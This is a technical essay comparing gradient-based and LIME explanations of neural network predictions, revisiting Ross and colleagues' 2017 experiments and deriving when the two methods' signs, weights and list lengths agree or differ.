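The gradient and LIME differed on the rest of the image. The gradient has an entry for every pixel, and for a black pixel it describes what would happen if that pixel became brighter. It therefore showed where an extra line outside the digit would strengthen the 7 or turn it into something else. LIME worked with superpixels and filled whole patches at a time, which made it better at showing that the main body of the digit mattered. Ross and colleagues consider this an advantage of LIME. Neither picture seems wrong, since the gradient describes small additions and LIME describes large removals.

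Several later papers use datasets with the same name or the same idea, but their accuracies are not comparable with the 55 per cent. Shao and colleagues kept the random corner but used a smaller network, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, which reached 100 per cent in training but did no better than guessing on the test images. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in each corner and uses a different type of network, whose accuracy dropped from 98.7 to 72.5 per cent. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), the decoy is a coloured patch beside the digit, and the two randomly swap places.

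The basic effect recurs across these versions. Shao and colleagues also found that the gradients of their ordinary network pointed mainly to the squares, which reproduces the part of the 2017 result about gradients.

### Iris-Cancer

The fourth dataset is a table in which Ross and colleagues joined 100 flowers from the Iris dataset, 50 from each of two species, to records from a breast cancer dataset. Each row has four flower measurements and 30 tumour measurements. The flowers and tumours are unrelated, but either set of measurements helps to predict the row's class.

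The network averaged 92 per cent accuracy on the test rows over 350 random train-test splits of the table. When Ross and colleagues removed the four Iris columns from the test rows, average accuracy fell to 81 per cent and the results varied more. The network therefore depended on the Iris columns to some extent, and a good explanation should list them.

The gradients had large entries for Iris columns. LIME found only one important feature, from the cancer data, and this did not change when Ross and colleagues tried other ways of generating the altered rows. They conclude that gradients were more faithful here. Of the four datasets, only this one had both a clear difference between the methods' answers and outside evidence to decide between them.

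The evidence is good but indirect. An accuracy of 81 per cent is far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so the networks also made heavy use of the cancer columns. LIME's explanation may well have been correct about its single feature but badly incomplete. The fall of 11 percentage points is an average over many networks and rows, while a local explanation concerns one row. The fall makes it very likely that the Iris columns mattered to many predictions, but it can't confirm the weights for any particular prediction.

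Ross and colleagues suggest that the table may be a pathological case for LIME, which works best when it can hide a few meaningful chunks of an input. They are not surprised that gradients do better when the inputs are truly continuous.

Later theoretical work showed that LIME can miss an important column even when the model is very simple. Garreau and von Luxburg applied the tabular version to the function 10x_1 − 10x_2, with eight other columns that had no effect. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave x_1 and x_2 weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the weight of x_2 disappeared. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to the package's default procedure and finds that weights can cancel there too.

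It is unclear whether this happened with Iris-Cancer. Both analyses concern the version of LIME that divides columns into ranges, but Ross and colleagues list the continuous version for this dataset in their timings. They also do not report the kernel width or how well the surrogate fitted the network, so it is difficult to tell whether the result reflects a general weakness of LIME or an unlucky setting.

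### Running times

Ross and colleagues also timed both methods. The last column of the table divides LIME's time by the gradient's.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME | Gradient | Ratio (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris-Cancer | 34 | 0.03 s | 0.000019 s | 1,600 |
| Toy Color | 75 | 1.03 s | 0.000013 s | 79,000 |
| Decoy MNIST | 784 | 1.54 s | 0.000045 s | 34,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5,000 | 2.59 s | 0.000520 s | 5,000 |

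At these speeds, explaining all 1,796 newsgroup posts once would take LIME about 78 minutes and the gradient about one second.

The paper cautions that the times give only a sense of scale. Everything ran on a laptop, the gradient code was not optimised, and each dataset used a different version of LIME. Some of the figures look rough, since the gradient took less time on Toy Color than on Iris-Cancer, which has half as many inputs. The ratios between LIME's times and the gradients' also differ by a factor of about 50, so no single ratio should be quoted as the general speed advantage of gradients. The finding that gradients are faster is safe, though, because LIME needs so many more runs of the network.

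Ross and colleagues add that the time needed to compute the gradient depends on the length of the input vector, not the document. A long post takes no more time than a short one once each is a vector of 5,000 numbers. LIME needs more copies of a longer document to keep the explanation equally stable, because there are more words to delete.

### Agreement judged by eye

The paper concludes overall that gradients are "consistent with sample-based methods such as LIME", but faster and sometimes more faithful. The published evidence for consistency is nine tiny images, three newsgroup posts and one digit. Ross and colleagues refer readers to more newsgroup examples with their code, but do not explain how they chose the ones in the paper. They do not report the correlation between the two sets of weights, the number of shared features or how often the signs match over a test set.

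Such figures would have been quick to compute, since LIME took 2.59 seconds a post and could have explained a few hundred posts in under half an hour. The authors had little reason to compute them for a paper about training, but without them the study does not show how often the close match in the printed post would recur.

LIME's settings also changed between datasets, which adds to the difficulty. Toy Color used the table version with columns divided into ranges, Iris-Cancer used continuous values, and the other two used the image and text versions. These choices were sensible for different kinds of data, but they make the study four separate comparisons with one or a few examples each, and LIME's one clear failure came with a setting that the other three didn't share.

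The agreement also might not carry over to larger networks than those tested, because the gradient can change more over a short distance in a larger network. Ross and colleagues list "much bigger networks" as future work in their slides, although they say they have already tried their training method on mid-sized image networks.

More recent comparisons report measurements over whole test sets. *SSplain* (2025) compares ten explanation methods, including plain gradients and LIME, on ordinary MNIST. It measures a network's accuracy as the highlighted pixels are added or removed, and counts the pixels each explanation needs. Mihaila and colleagues score explanations of film reviews against words that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a line, got 0.665, and their results imply about 0.51 for LIME. These scores measure plausibility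 rather than agreement between the methods, but the gap would be surprising if the two usually gave the same words similar weights.

### What the authors concede, and the 2018 thesis

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients shrink far from the decision boundary. Gradients can also be hard to read when the individual inputs mean nothing to a person, such as single pixels or the numbers in a word2vec embedding, which represents a word as a list of numbers. In these cases, they write, gradients "trade interpretability for efficiency". They also think other methods are better at showing which parts of an input stand out as important.

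They still call gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", which is true for very small changes to the input but not necessarily for deleting a whole word.

Ross (2018) repeated the study a year later in a chapter of a master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*. The chapter has the same accuracies, times and main examples, and no new measurement of agreement. Ross left out the appendix with the two longer posts, which included the statement that the methods never disagree, without giving a reason. Ross also weakened a claim about a different part of the work, a search for alternative models that are equally accurate, by changing "we have spanned the space of possible models" to "we may have spanned" it.

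The new chapters are more critical of gradients than the paper was. Ross writes that people who work on computer vision tend not to look at raw input gradients, because they are noisy and hard to interpret. Methods such as SmoothGrad produce cleaner pictures, but Ross raises the possibility that they hide something real. If a network is sensitive to scattered background pixels, a noisy gradient describes it accurately, and the noise reflects a fault in the network.

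To test this idea, Ross trained image networks with a penalty on large gradients everywhere. These networks' gradients looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, though Ross makes no quantitative claim about this in the thesis. The finding complicates any comparison with LIME, because a gradient's readability depends partly on the network's training.

Ross names two further limits in a later chapter. Gradients describe a network's behaviour only close to a given input, and people often can't express what they want to know in terms of input features. Ross quotes an example from the psychologist Frank Keil about a man who takes a train to New York. Saying that the man had tickets for a Broadway show explains the trip well, while saying that he moved his right foot from the platform to the train and then his left is accurate but too low-level to be useful.

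## Why signs and weights match, and when they do not

On the newsgroup posts, Ross and colleagues found that the gradient and LIME gave shared words the same signs and similar weights. For a classifier that adds up weighted TF-IDF scores, both explanations have short formulas, and comparing them shows why the signs should match but the weights can differ.

### A model that is linear in TF-IDF

Let x_j be the TF-IDF score of word j in a post, and let the model be

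f(x) = λ_1 x_1 + λ_2 x_2 + …,

with a fixed coefficient λ_j for each word in the vocabulary. The gradient entry for word j is λ_j in every post.

LIME's weight takes more work, because it depends on the model's outputs for copies with words deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau derived it for a long post, a very large number of copies, and a kernel width so large that all copies count equally. The weight of word j is then about

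β_j ≈ 3 × (A_j − A).

Here A_j is the average output over the copies that still contain word j, and A is the mean of A_j over the distinct words in the post. A word gets a large positive weight if the output is higher in copies that contain it than in copies that contain other words.

Suppose a model outputs only the TF-IDF score of "church". In copies that still contain "church", LIME has deleted about a third of the post on average. The TF-IDF step rescales the remaining vector to length 1, which multiplies the score of "church" by about 1/√(1 − 1/3) = 1.225.

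Copies that contain another word, such as "friends", also contain "church" about two-thirds of the time. The share is above half because a copy that kept one word is more likely to have few deletions. When both words are present, about a quarter of the post is missing, so the factor is 1/√(1 − 1/4) = 1.155. Counting the copies without "church" as zero lowers the average to 0.770. LIME's weight for "church" is therefore 3 × (1.225 − 0.770), or about 1.36, times the word's score in the original post. For "friends" the two averages are equal, so the weight is about zero.

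LIME's weights for a sum of two models are the sums of its weights for each model. For the full linear model this gives

β_j ≈ 1.36 × λ_j × x_j.

The factor 1.36 is the same for every word, so LIME behaves like gradient times input rather than the gradient itself. If the TF-IDF step did not rescale each copy, the factor would be 1.

In the following invented example, two words have coefficients of 2.0 and −1.5 and TF-IDF scores of 0.30 and 0.10.

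| Word | TF-IDF score | Gradient | Gradient times input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| church | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.816 |
| edu | 0.10 | −1.5 | −0.15 | −0.204 |

The signs match because a TF-IDF score is never negative, so multiplying λ by it can't reverse the sign. The proportions differ because the two words have different scores. In absolute value, the gradient gives "edu" three-quarters of the weight of "church", and LIME gives it one quarter. If both words had a score of 0.20, LIME's weights would be 0.544 for "church" and −0.408 for "edu", which is also a proportion of three-quarters.

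So the theory supports the 2017 finding about signs better than the finding about weights. With scikit-learn's default formula, a word that occurs four times in a post has four times the score of an equally rare word that occurs once, and LIME would weight it four times as heavily for the same coefficient. The way LIME selects words may partly explain why the shades match closely in the published pictures. LIME lists the words with the largest products of coefficient and score, which tends to leave out words with low scores, so the words that both methods mark may have fairly similar scores.

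Besides the large kernel width, the formula assumes that no single word dominates the post's TF-IDF vector and that LIME fits all the words at once. The LIME package normally keeps only ten words. Words tend to survive together in LIME's copies, so dropping some of them from the final fit can shift the weights of the others. Mardaoui and Garreau checked the formula on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, using linear models with random coefficients. With the default kernel width of 0.25, 5,000 copies and all words kept in the fit, the weights from 100 runs on a review with 29 distinct words were close to the predicted ones. With a width of 0.05, the predicted weights were larger in magnitude than the observed ones.

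The newsgroup network's score is linear only while the same hidden units stay active, and deleting half the words of a post can change which units are active. But the signs can still match when a model is far from linear. In the earlier logistic model, deleting "church" lowers the probability whatever else the copy contains, as long as the other scores stay fixed, so any average of these changes also has the right sign. LIME's weights in that model were also closer in proportion to gradient times input than to the gradient. "Church" outweighed "edu" by 1.5 to 1 in the gradient, 2.25 to 1 in gradient times input and about 2.5 to 1 in LIME.

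### A classifier with attention

Modern text models use attention, a mechanism that gives each token a share of influence on the output. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the gradient and LIME's weights for a classifier with a single attention layer. In simplified form, with one set of attention shares, its output is

f = α_1 W v_1 + α_2 W v_2 + …,

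where α_t is the attention share of token t, v_t is a vector computed from the token's embedding, and W is the final layer, which turns that vector into a number.

Gradient times input for token t starts with α_t W v_t, the token's own term in the sum. To this it adds a correction, because changing the token also changes how the model distributes its attention. LIME's weight is approximately

(3/2) × (α_t W v_t − α_h W v_h),

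where h is the placeholder that replaces a deleted token at that position. The two explanations therefore share their leading term and differ in the rest. If a word happens to contribute about as much as the placeholder would, LIME gives it a weight near zero, while gradient times input may not. The choice of placeholder matters for this reason.

In one of the paper's examples, a model judges the sentiment of a text containing the word "questionable". All the methods tested marked the word as important, but only LIME and gradient times input showed it counting against a positive verdict. The other gradient methods reduced each token's gradient to its average or its length. A length is never negative, and the average gradient over embedding coordinates ignores the embedding's values, so neither is guaranteed to show the direction of the token's contribution.

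Lopardo and colleagues found that their formula for LIME fitted the software's output well on reviews a few dozen tokens long. The formula is an approximation that holds for long documents, and they have no such formula for models with several layers.

### LIME with Gaussian noise is SmoothGrad

For inputs that can vary continuously, such as the columns of a table, a version of LIME agrees exactly with a gradient method. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) call this version C-LIME in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. It makes altered copies of the input by adding normally distributed noise, weights them equally, and fits an ordinary linear model to the outputs. It doesn't divide columns into ranges or limit the number of features.

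SmoothGrad averages the gradient over the same kind of noisy copies. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same explanation in expectation, meaning in the limit of infinitely many copies. The argument is short when there is only one feature. Let a be a noisy copy of x, with noise of variance σ². The slope of the least-squares line through the outputs is

cov(a, f(a)) / σ²,

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how the noisy input and the output vary together. A result called Stein's lemma states that, for normally distributed a,

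cov(a, f(a)) = σ² × E[f′(a)],

where E means the average over the noise. Dividing by σ² shows that the slope of the line equals the average derivative, which is SmoothGrad. The lemma itself follows from integration by parts. If q is the density of the noisy input, then (a − x) q(a) = −σ² q′(a), and moving the derivative from q to f gives the result. With many features, the same steps give

C-LIME = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)) = E[∇f(a)] = SmoothGrad,

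where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

For example, the gradient of f(x) = x³ at x = 1 is 3. If we add noise with standard deviation 0.5 to x, the derivative 3x² averages 3 × (1 + 0.25) = 3.75, and a line fitted to the outputs at these noisy inputs has the same slope. Both values fall towards 3 as the noise shrinks.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small neural networks for three tables of data: one artificial, one about company bankruptcies and one about online shopping. The distance between the two explanations shrank as the number of copies grew, and about 100 copies were enough for a close match. SmoothGrad stabilized faster than C-LIME.

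The equality holds only for functions without jumps. For a random forest, SmoothGrad gives zero, but a line fitted to the forest's outputs still has a slope. The equality also doesn't cover LIME as people usually run it on text, where each word is either kept or deleted. Adding small noise to an input can give a different result from deleting it, even for a smooth function. For example, sin(x) is 0 at both x = π and x = 0, so changing the input from π to zero leaves the output the same, while the gradient at π is −1.

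### Image LIME and Integrated Gradients

Because LIME for images switches each superpixel on or off independently, its formula is simpler than the one for text. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, showed that with a very large kernel width, the weight of superpixel j is

β_j = 2 × (E[f | superpixel j is on] − E[f]).

Since each superpixel is on in half the copies, this equals the average output with the superpixel on minus the average output with it off.

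For a model that is linear in the pixels, with coefficient λ_u for pixel u, the weight becomes

β_j = sum over the pixels u in superpixel j of λ_u × (x_u − r_u),

where r_u is the replacement value that LIME uses when the superpixel is off. If the replacement is black, so that r_u = 0, this is gradient times input added up over the patch. With the default replacement, the patch's average colour, a patch whose pixels all have nearly that colour gets a weight near zero even if the model's coefficients there are large. For a linear model, the kernel width makes no difference to these weights.

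Garreau and Mardaoui then asked whether the formula could approximate LIME on a real network if they treated the network as roughly linear. The gradient at the photograph can poorly predict how the network's output changes between the photograph and the replacement image, so they used the average gradient from Integrated Gradients, with the replacement image as the baseline. The formula then gives each superpixel the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores.

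Agreement between Integrated Gradients and LIME was measured on the five superpixels with the largest positive scores under each method, as the number of shared superpixels divided by the number that appeared in either list. For a network with one hidden layer, the average over 1,000 small images was 0.99. For Inception on larger photographs it was 0.35, which corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five. Random choices would give about 0.05. The exact weights differed considerably. Integrated Gradients is therefore a good guide to LIME on simple networks and a rough one on large networks. However, the larger networks were also tested on different photographs, so it is hard to attribute the weaker agreement to size alone.

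### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) puts these connections into one framework. It treats an explanation as a linear model g that approximates the network f on altered versions of the input. Methods differ in how they alter the input, called the neighbourhood, and in the loss, which measures how badly g fits f. The loss can compare either their outputs or their gradients.

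The last two of the framework's eight methods are occlusion and KernelSHAP. Occlusion hides one feature at a time and records the change in output. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to copies of the input with features switched on or off, but it derives the sample weights from a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game.

| Method | How it alters the input | What g has to match |
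|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds normal noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds normal noise | gradients |
| Input gradient | adds normal noise that shrinks to nothing | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient times input | multiplies the whole input by a number very close to 1 | gradients |
| LIME | sets random features to zero, favouring copies close to the original | outputs |
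| KernelSHAP | sets random features to zero, with the game-based weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | singles out one feature at a time | outputs |

The framework also gives a test, which Han and colleagues call model recovery. If f is linear, with coefficients w, a good approximation should be able to return w. The methods that add noise return w, while the other five return w multiplied by the input, feature by feature. This is the same difference that the TF-IDF formula shows, but without the factor of 1.36.

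They confirmed it on a linear model that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, such as health spending and other economic and demographic figures. Explanations of a neural network trained on the same data fell into the same two groups. SmoothGrad was close to the plain gradients, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input resembled one another.

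Han and colleagues recommend methods that pass the test, which for continuous data means the ones that add noise. That advice suits someone who wants to know how the model responds to small changes. A reader of a newsgroup post may prefer the product, because it is zero for words absent from the post and shows what the words present contributed. The framework doesn't settle which a reader should want. Han and colleagues also prove that no single explanation fits a non-linear model in every neighbourhood.

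Because so many choices affect the result, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist for studies that use such methods. Researchers would report, among other things, when a feature counts as present, which baseline they used, and how they generated the altered copies.

### When input values are negative

The argument about signs depended on TF-IDF scores being zero or positive. Many other inputs can be negative. Embeddings contain numbers of either sign, and people who prepare tables for a neural network usually rescale each column to average zero.

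Suppose a lender's model is linear and income has a coefficient of 2. An applicant's income is 0.8 standard deviations below average, so its rescaled value is −0.8. The gradient for income is +2, and gradient times input is 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6. Both numbers are correct, because a higher income would raise this applicant's score, but the applicant's actual income makes the score lower than an average income would.

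LIME can give income a positive or negative weight for the same model, depending on one setting. By default, LIME groups incomes into ranges. An income this low would normally fall in the bottom quarter, and being there rather than in a higher range lowers the score, so the weight is negative. With the ranges turned off, LIME fits a slope to the income values, and the weight is positive. The negative weight therefore doesn't mean that more income would lower the score.

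### Redundant words

Even with inputs that are never negative, the methods can part when the effect of one word depends on another. Take again the post that contains both "church" and "Christ", where either word is enough for the model, and let the output then be 1. Let z_1 and z_2 be 1 when the respective word is present and 0 when it is absent. Then

f = 1 − (1 − z_1)(1 − z_2).

The derivative with respect to z_1 is 1 − z_2, which is 0 because the post contains both words. By symmetry, the derivative with respect to z_2 is also 0. A gradient explanation would therefore omit both words, even though the prediction depends on them.

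If LIME deletes each word independently with probability one half and counts all copies equally, "church" gets a weight of 0.5. Adding "church" changes the output by 0 in a copy with "Christ" and by 1 in a copy without it, and the weight is the average of these two changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proves that, for any model and any number of features, a linear fit that counts all on-off combinations equally gives each feature a weight equal to the average effect of adding it. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value.

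The methods differ here because the gradient keeps all the other words in place, while LIME averages over copies in which many of them are gone. The gradient's use of tiny changes does not cause the zero. When z_2 is fixed, f is linear in z_1, so the derivative is exactly the effect of deleting "church" completely, which is zero as long as "Christ" remains.

Integrated Gradients also gives 0.5 if it starts from an empty post. Along the straight path from there, both words have the same value t, so the derivative is 1 − t, which averages 0.5 as t goes from 0 to 1.

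This match with LIME doesn't hold for every interaction. If a model outputs 1 only when three particular words are all present, the gradient gives each word a weight of 1, because deleting any one of them reduces the output to 0. Integrated Gradients gives each a third, and LIME with half-probability deletion gives each a quarter. LIME for text deletes words differently, and by Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas it gives each a weight of about 0.3 in a long post with a large kernel width. All four methods weight the three words equally, but the size of the weight depends on the method.

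### When an interaction reverses the sign

An interaction between words can also produce opposite signs. Suppose a film review contains "funny" and "not", with z_1 for "funny" and z_2 for "not", and the model's score for a positive review is

f = z_1 − 1.6 × z_1 × z_2.

"Funny" scores 1 on its own and −0.6 when "not" is also in the review. The derivative with respect to z_1 is 1 − 1.6 z_2, which is −0.6 in this review, so by the gradient "funny" counts against a positive verdict. LIME, which here deletes each word with probability one half, averages the effect of "funny" with and without "not". The average is (−0.6 + 1)/2 = +0.2, which makes "funny" count in favour.

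Again, both numbers are correct. Deleting "funny" from this review would raise the score from −0.6 to 0, as the gradient indicates. LIME's weight is positive because "funny" raises the score more in the copies without "not" than it lowers it in the copies with "not". But a person trying to understand this review's score would probably find LIME's plus sign misleading.

Both LIME and the gradient explain a sum of models by adding up the explanations of its parts. If a model adds the separate effects of single words to interactions between words, the two methods can therefore differ in sign on a text only because of the interactions, provided the effects of single words don't reverse as their scores change. The matching signs in Ross and colleagues' pictures suggest that the words both methods marked affected the newsgroup network mostly separately, or interacted too weakly to reverse a sign.

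### Kernel width and sampling

The sign of a LIME weight can also depend on the kernel width, as it did for the word "came" in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiment. The "not funny" model shows how this can happen. Write S_p for the average, over LIME's copies, of the sample weight multiplied by 1 if p particular words all survive and by 0 otherwise. In a long post, Mardaoui and Garreau's results imply that a model that needs p words together gives each of them a LIME weight of about

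(S_p − S_(p+1)) / (S_1 − S_2).

For two words this comes to about 0.80 at a kernel width of 0.1, 0.63 at the default of 0.25, and 0.5 when the width is very large. Multiplying by −1.6 and adding 1 gives the weight of "funny":

| Kernel width | LIME's weight for "funny" |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.27 |
| 0.25 (default) | −0.01 |
| very large | +0.20 |

A narrow kernel favours copies with few deletions, which usually still contain "not", while a wide kernel gives more weight to copies without it. At the default width the two effects nearly cancel, and LIME would probably leave "funny" off its list. Mardaoui and Garreau don't trace the cause of the sign change for "came", but an interaction of this kind would be enough to produce it.

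Narrowing the kernel to make LIME agree with the gradient often makes LIME fail before the two agree. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) used the tabular version of LIME, without grouping feature values into ranges, to explain a random forest that classifies wines. Raising the kernel width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. Lowering it to 0.1 made every weight zero, because almost all the sample weight fell on the original row and LIME had nothing to compare it with.

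*GLIME* (2023) describes a similar problem with images, where LIME makes hardly any copies close to the original. When the sample weights are very small, the ridge regression penalty outweighs the errors and pulls all of LIME's weights towards zero.

Gaudel and colleagues propose generating the copies close to the input from the start. For an image, their method fades superpixels slightly towards black instead of removing them. As the fading weakens, the weights approach the derivative of the output with respect to each superpixel's brightness, which equals gradient times input summed over its pixels. For a table, the method adds Gaussian noise, and the weights approach the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. They can't define the method for text, because a word can't be partly removed from a document.

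How LIME generates its copies also affects its explanations for tables. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compared six ways of generating them for 250 predictions on Adult, a standard table of census records. Relative to a reference method that drew complete rows from real data, shuffling values between rows changed the top feature in 16 to 20 per cent of cases, and LIME's own procedure changed it in 90 per cent. An anomaly detector flagged 36 per cent of LIME's copies as unusual, compared with 4 per cent of the reference copies. LIME's procedure differs from the others in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

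Gradient methods that average over perturbed inputs have the same weakness. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the sign of a feature's score can depend on how strongly the method perturbs the input. If the score changes continuously from negative to positive, some setting in between must give the feature a score of zero. The paper therefore recommends squaring the gradients before averaging them, so that positive and negative values can't cancel. Squared gradients can rank features by importance, but they no longer show whether a word counted for or against the class.

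## Why LIME lists fewer features

In the newsgroup pictures, LIME marked fewer words than the gradient did. Ross and colleagues call its explanations of very long documents "often overly sparse" and note that they left out many words that the gradient marked as significant. The length of LIME's lists depends mostly on a number that the user chooses, so a short list is weak evidence that the network relies on only a few words.

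### The limit K

LIME lists at most K words, regardless of the post's length. At the package's default of 10, the list covers a fifth of the distinct words in a post that has 50, and a fiftieth in a post that has 500. This limit alone would make LIME look sparsest on the longest documents. Ross and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of LIME's shorter lists, but they do not report the K they used for the newsgroup posts.

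The Lasso, which selects the words in the 2016 paper, affects which words appear much more than how many, because K determines where it stops adding them. The ridge penalty in the package's final fit doesn't shorten the list either. Agarwal and colleagues worked out its effect on C-LIME, the version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise. If the noise has variance σ² for every feature and the penalty has strength λ, each weight is multiplied by

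σ² / (σ² + λ).

All the weights shrink in the same proportion, and none becomes zero.

Without the limit, LIME's explanations are long too. The lime package has a setting that ignores K and keeps every word. ferret, another Python library for explaining text models, sets K to the number of tokens, so LIME scores all of them. C-LIME, which has no such limit, gives explanations as dense as SmoothGrad's.

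Suppose one network uses three words of a post and another uses three hundred. With K = 10, LIME returns ten words for both. The first network's list would have seven weights close to zero, so a reader might guess that only three words matter. Nothing in the second network's list would show that the network uses 290 other words.

The Iris-Cancer result probably has a different cause. LIME found one important column there, and a limit on the number of columns would explain this only if K was 1. More likely, the other weights were too small to notice.

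### Words outside the post

Unlike the gradient, LIME scores only words in the post. For a post with 150 distinct words, this reduces the maximum length of the list from 5,000 to 150, and K then reduces it to 10. A fair comparison of the two methods can drop the gradient's entries for absent words, or use gradient times input, which is zero for those words. The gradient could still list up to 150 words.

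### Whether LIME misses words in long posts

Ross and colleagues also suggest that LIME may make too few altered copies, so that in a long enough document it is unlikely to delete every word at least once. Ross repeats this in the 2018 thesis. However, the way LIME chooses its deletions rules out this explanation.

For a post with d distinct words, LIME draws the number of deletions uniformly from 1 to d, so the average is (d + 1)/2. Each word is equally likely to be among the deleted ones. The probability that a copy lacks a given word is therefore

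(1/d) × (d + 1)/2 = (d + 1)/(2d).

This is 0.503 for a post with 150 distinct words and 0.5005 for one with 1,000. Length hardly affects it, because LIME deletes more words from a longer post.

LIME's default settings produce 4,999 altered copies of a post. The chance that a particular word survives in all of them is less than 1 in 10^1,500. Even with only 20 copies of a post containing 1,000 distinct words, the chance that any word survives in all 20 is about 1 in 1,000.

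LIME gives more weight to copies with few deletions, but the suggestion still fails because, at the default kernel width, the copies that lack a given word carry about 30 per cent of the total sample weight.

The calculation assumes that the 2017 study used this sampler, which it almost certainly did. Ross and colleagues used the package's text version to explain the newsgroup posts. Ribeiro and colleagues had described the sampling scheme in 2016, and Mardaoui and Garreau describe the same scheme in the October 2020 package. Small differences between versions wouldn't change the result. For example, if the number of deletions ran only from 1 to d − 1, each word would be missing from exactly half the copies on average.

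The suggestion would make more sense for a sampler that deletes one random word per copy. Such a sampler would miss about seven words if it made 5,000 copies of a post with 1,000 distinct words. Ross and colleagues are right that LIME's output can vary more between runs on longer documents, but only the choice of words varies, and LIME still lists K of them.

### Why a gradient is dense

The calculation of a gradient does not limit how many entries are non-zero. In Ross and colleagues' network, a word's entry is zero only if the products of the weights along its routes through the active units add up to exactly zero, which rarely happens in training. The small penalty they included on the squared weights shrinks the weights for useless words but does not bring them all the way to zero. Nearly all of the 5,000 entries will therefore be non-zero, including those for words with practically no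 effect on the prediction. Neither the number of non-zero entries nor the length of a LIME list is good evidence of how many words the network uses.

A gradient explanation becomes short when someone leaves out the small entries. Ross and colleagues' usual cut-off tended to keep 2 to 5 per cent of entries, which would be 100 to 250 words in a vector of 5,000. They found that the average number kept falls roughly exponentially as the cut-off rises. If that pattern holds down to a cut-off of zero, halving the cut-off would keep 14 to 22 per cent of the entries, or about 700 to 1,100 words. The newsgroup pictures use shading instead of a cut-off, but the effect is similar because words with small weights are too faint to notice.

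LIME's image explanations are also short because, by default, the package's display function shows only five superpixels, all of which count in favour of the class.

### Ways to measure sparsity

The simplest measure is the number of weights with an absolute value above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is the number of non-zero weights. Ross and colleagues instead apply their cut-off to the magnitude ratio, which is each weight's absolute value divided by the largest absolute value.

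The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, needs no threshold. Let a_1 to a_N be the absolute weights in order from smallest to largest. Then

G = 2 × (1·a_1 + 2·a_2 + … + N·a_N) / [N × (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_N)] − (N + 1)/N.

The index is 0 if all the weights are equal and 1 − 1/N if one feature has all the weight, so a higher value means a sparser explanation.

In the following invented example, the vocabulary has ten words and the post contains six of them. LIME's weights are half the gradient's for every word in the post, and for simplicity the refit with K = 3 leaves them unchanged.

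| Word | In the post? | Gradient | LIME, no limit | LIME, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| church | yes | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| service | no | 0.8 | none | none |
| edu | yes | −0.7 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| friends | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| freedom | no | −0.4 | none | none |
| 13 | yes | 0.2 | 0.10 | none |
| host | yes | −0.1 | −0.05 | none |
| people | yes | −0.1 | −0.05 | none |
| bible | no | 0.1 | none | none |
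| keith | no | −0.1 | none | none |

The measures give quite different pictures of these three explanations:

| Measure | Gradient | LIME, no limit | LIME, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Absolute weights above 0.15 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| At least 67% of the largest | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gini index, whole vocabulary | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Gini index, words in the post | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

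Counting non-zero weights makes the gradient explanation look more than three times as long as LIME's with K = 3. By the magnitude ratio, the gradient explanation has only one more word than LIME's, and the limit K makes no difference. The fixed threshold of 0.15 is misleading here because the two methods' weights are in different units. "13" passes the threshold for the gradient but not for LIME, although it has a fifth of the weight of "church" in both.

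The two Gini rows separate the effect of absent words from the effect of K. Across the words in the post, the gradient and LIME without a feature limit are equally sparse, because their weights are in the same proportions. A fair comparison should therefore use both methods to score the same words and let LIME keep all of them.

### What a short list hides

A short list leaves out words and can also distort the weights of the words it keeps. Suppose sixty words in a long post each add 0.01 to the predicted probability. With K = 10, LIME must omit fifty of them, and random variation between its copies of the post determines which ten it lists.

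The ten listed words then get too much weight. Because words tend to survive together in LIME's copies, least squares assigns part of the omitted words' effect to the listed words. If ρ is the correlation between the presence of any two words across the copies, and B is the sum of the omitted words' weights, each listed weight rises by

ρB / (1 − ρ + Kρ).

Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that ρ is about 0.20 at the default kernel width. In this example B is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so each listed word gets a weight of about 0.046 instead of 0.01. A reader would conclude that only these ten words matter, and would expect deleting one of them to have more than four times its real effect.

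The R² that the package reports would be about 0.76, which does not clearly indicate that the list omits fifty of the sixty equally important words. Running LIME again with a larger K is a better check, because the listed weights would fall noticeably. The distortion is small if the omitted words that count for the class roughly cancel those that count against it.

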